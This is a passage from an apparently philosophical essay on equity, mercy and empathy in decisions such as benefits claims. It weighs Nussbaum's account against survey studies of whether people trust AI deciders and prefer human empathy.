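Even if a minister accepts responsibility for the whole system, nobody may ever have thought about this particular man. Martha Nussbaum's essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993) helps explain why that could matter. She begins with Aristotle, who said that laws sometimes give the wrong result because they are general. A good judge corrects the law to fit the case, which Aristotle called equity. He compared it to the strip of soft metal that builders on Lesbos bent to measure curved stones. The benefits office needs equity when a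 rule about missed assessments stops the payments of a man who was in hospital.

Mercy goes further, since it can apply even when he has no excuse that the rules recognise. If he missed the assessment because he was drunk, an official who learned that he began drinking after his son died might still reduce the penalty. Nussbaum takes this idea from Seneca, who thought a merciful judge should be inclined to leniency even towards guilty people. She compares such a judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from the inside and sees how he came to do wrong, but still thinks it was wrong. The judge also knows that she has faults and might have done the same in the offender's circumstances.

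American law recognises part of this idea. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder, partly because the law prevented anyone from considering the convicted person's character and history. The Court did not say that considering these would always lead to a lighter sentence. On this view, a defendant can have a right to individual attention even if it doesn't change his sentence.

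People who grant mercy based on their feelings tend to grant it unevenly, as Prinz's example of jurors who were lenient to regretful defendants suggests. The man who tells the official about his son may get a reduced penalty, while a man with the same history who is too proud to mention it gets the full penalty. The Supreme Court has tried to preserve attention to each defendant while avoiding this unevenness. In *California v. Brown* (1987), it allowed a judge to instruct jurors not to let mere sympathy sway them.

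This objection applies less to Nussbaum's account than to ordinary pity, because her judge has to find out about the proud man's life too. This resembles the deliberate imagining that Persson and Savulescu recommend, and has the same weakness, that busy people won't always do it. How serious the inequality is also depends on whether mercy for one person leaves others worse off. Moving one file up the queue makes other claimants wait longer, but waiving one man's penalty doesn't raise anyone else's. The proud man can still complain that the official treated him worse for no good reason, but the best remedy might be to waive his penalty too. A system that showed mercy to nobody would treat the two men equally by making both pay the full penalty.

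A language model could do much of what equity requires. It could notice the hospital dates, ask every claimant the same questions about his circumstances, and point out when the rule didn't fit, and it might do this more consistently than a tired official. But it could not truthfully tell the man that it might have done the same in his place. It is doubtful that an office owes him that, but Nussbaum's argument gives a reason to let him appeal a refusal to a person who could truthfully say it.

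### Whether people trust a decider without empathy

Philosophers can only guess how much this matters to the people concerned. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to rate how two decisions were made, one about a prison sentence and the other about a meal plan. In some versions an AI model decided alone, and in others a judge or chef decided with its help.

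People found the process about equally trustworthy whether the AI or a person decided, with averages of 2.2 and 2.3 out of 4, a difference that was not significant. They liked the process slightly more when a person decided, but thought the AI would be slightly more consistent. It mattered more whether anyone could see how the model reached its recommendations and whether people knew how it had been trained. Every version involved AI, however, so the survey can't show how people would have rated a judge working alone.

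Respondents disagreed sharply, though the averages did not show it. Some trusted the AI to sentence people because it had no emotions. One expected it to give a fair sentence, whereas a judge's feelings might make them severe or lenient. Others distrusted it for the same reason, and one wrote that it "lacks empathy and intuition". Another expected a fair sentence but was uneasy that there would be no way to get "more leniency based on appeal to the judge". Nobody mentioned empathy when discussing the meal plan, so people may want it only where a decision could do serious harm.

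In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found the same division among 20 Americans they interviewed about who should receive a kidney. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in such decisions, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some hoped AI would be more objective than they were. They suspected, for example, that being parents had led them to favour patients with children. One participant wanted to avoid guilt by having the computer do "the cold math". Another thought it would be frightening if the decision-maker no longer felt that a person's life has value.

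Twenty people are too few to estimate what the public thinks, but interviews can reveal people's reasons. The most troubling reason is the wish to avoid guilt. If everyone involved treats the computer as responsible for the choice, perhaps nobody will feel responsible for checking whether it chose well.

One explanation for the distrust is that people use emotion as evidence of character. In a comment piece published by the Oxford Martin School, psychologists describe nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Participants generally trusted someone who would sacrifice one person to save several less than someone who refused. But if the person willing to make the sacrifice said the choice had been difficult, participants trusted him as much as the one who refused. The experiments only tested trust in people, so the psychologists' suggestion that machines arouse distrust in the same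 way is an extrapolation.

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports more direct evidence from Simon Myers and Jim Everett, who found that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and trust them less when they give utilitarian advice. If so, some of the distrust may come from the answers people expect from machines rather than from the machines' lack of feeling.

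Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from following the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's recommendations.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between empathy from a human and from an AI. In three of their four studies, participants imagined events such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They then chose a card from a deck labelled "human" or one labelled "AI" and read a sympathetic reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, people described events from their own lives and later received replies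 written for them.

| Participants | Chose the human | How much higher they rated AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults online, describing their own lives | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows the gap on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for how empathetic the replies seemed in the others. The AI replies also made people feel more heard. The gap was large when the human replies came from undergraduate research assistants, and much smaller when they came from people chosen for their skill, including some trained crisis responders. People's preference for humans was also modest. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

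One theory is that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter. The results support only part of this. People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort, especially if a human had written it, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure what participants meant by this, and some may have answered as if the AI were a person.

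The human writers were also strangers. In the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* about the research, Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them well, which would fit Noddings's view of care as a relationship. Claimants and officials are usually strangers, so the studies may resemble dealings with a benefits office more than a friendship. But they measured whom people want comfort from, and people who prefer a human for that may not prefer one for calculating their payments.

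In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They took 20 readers' dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column, and had GPT-4 answer them in his style. In a pilot study with 187 people, including clergy and academics who work on ethics, participants who compared the two answers without knowing who wrote them chose the AI's 57 per cent of the time.

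The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6 per cent of cases. The second read both answers with the sources named and chose Appiah's answer 53.2 per cent of the time. The third read them with the sources hidden and chose his answer in 46.3 per cent of cases.

The researchers asked the first group whom they would rather get advice from, and the other groups which answer was more useful, so the fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may not mean that people lose their reluctance once they see good advice from a machine. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people look for somebody "who has suffered, who has loved". The last two groups are easier to compare, because both answered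 the same question about the same advice. Naming the sources moved about 7 in every 100 choices from the AI to Appiah.

None of these ratings shows that the advice was right. Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Most readers will probably find an answer useful if it is close to what they already think, even on questions where most of them are wrong.

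### How much weight preferences should have

A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept the decider's authority, even when the result goes against them. Their preferences about who decides matter more to legitimacy in a benefits office than in a newspaper column, because a reader who dislikes Appiah's advice can ignore it, while a claimant has no other office to go to. If many claimants want a person to hear them, an office that uses a machine anyway is exercising power over them on terms they reject. The office may also learn less from claimants if they tell a machine less than they would tell a person.

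But people can accept a decision that isn't legitimate. An office could probably reduce objections by not telling claimants that a machine had decided. Meincke and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which people read human and AI recommendations together before learning who wrote which, and they acknowledge that it raises questions about manipulation. Hiding the machine's role from claimants would make the decision less legitimate, because they couldn't object to something they didn't know about.

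Preferences are weaker evidence about which decision is better. People offered less to sick children described as Russian, though those children's needs were no smaller. Preferences about deciders can also rest on false beliefs, such as that machines have no biases or that officials always read the file. People also disagree, and no single decider can satisfy both those who want a judge with feelings and those who want one without.

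An office could let each claimant choose. Suppose that the official gets 8 claims in every 100 wrong and the program gets 5 wrong. If 60 out of 100 claimants choose the official, the office should expect this many mistakes:

(60 × 0.08) + (40 × 0.05) = 6.8

That is 1.8 more than if the program decided every claim. But the claimants who chose the official accepted the extra risk themselves, and some may reasonably think an answer from a person is worth it. By contrast, if 60 per cent of the public voted for surgeons to allocate kidneys without a more accurate program, the extra mistakes would also affect patients who had voted the other way, and most of the voters would never need a kidney.
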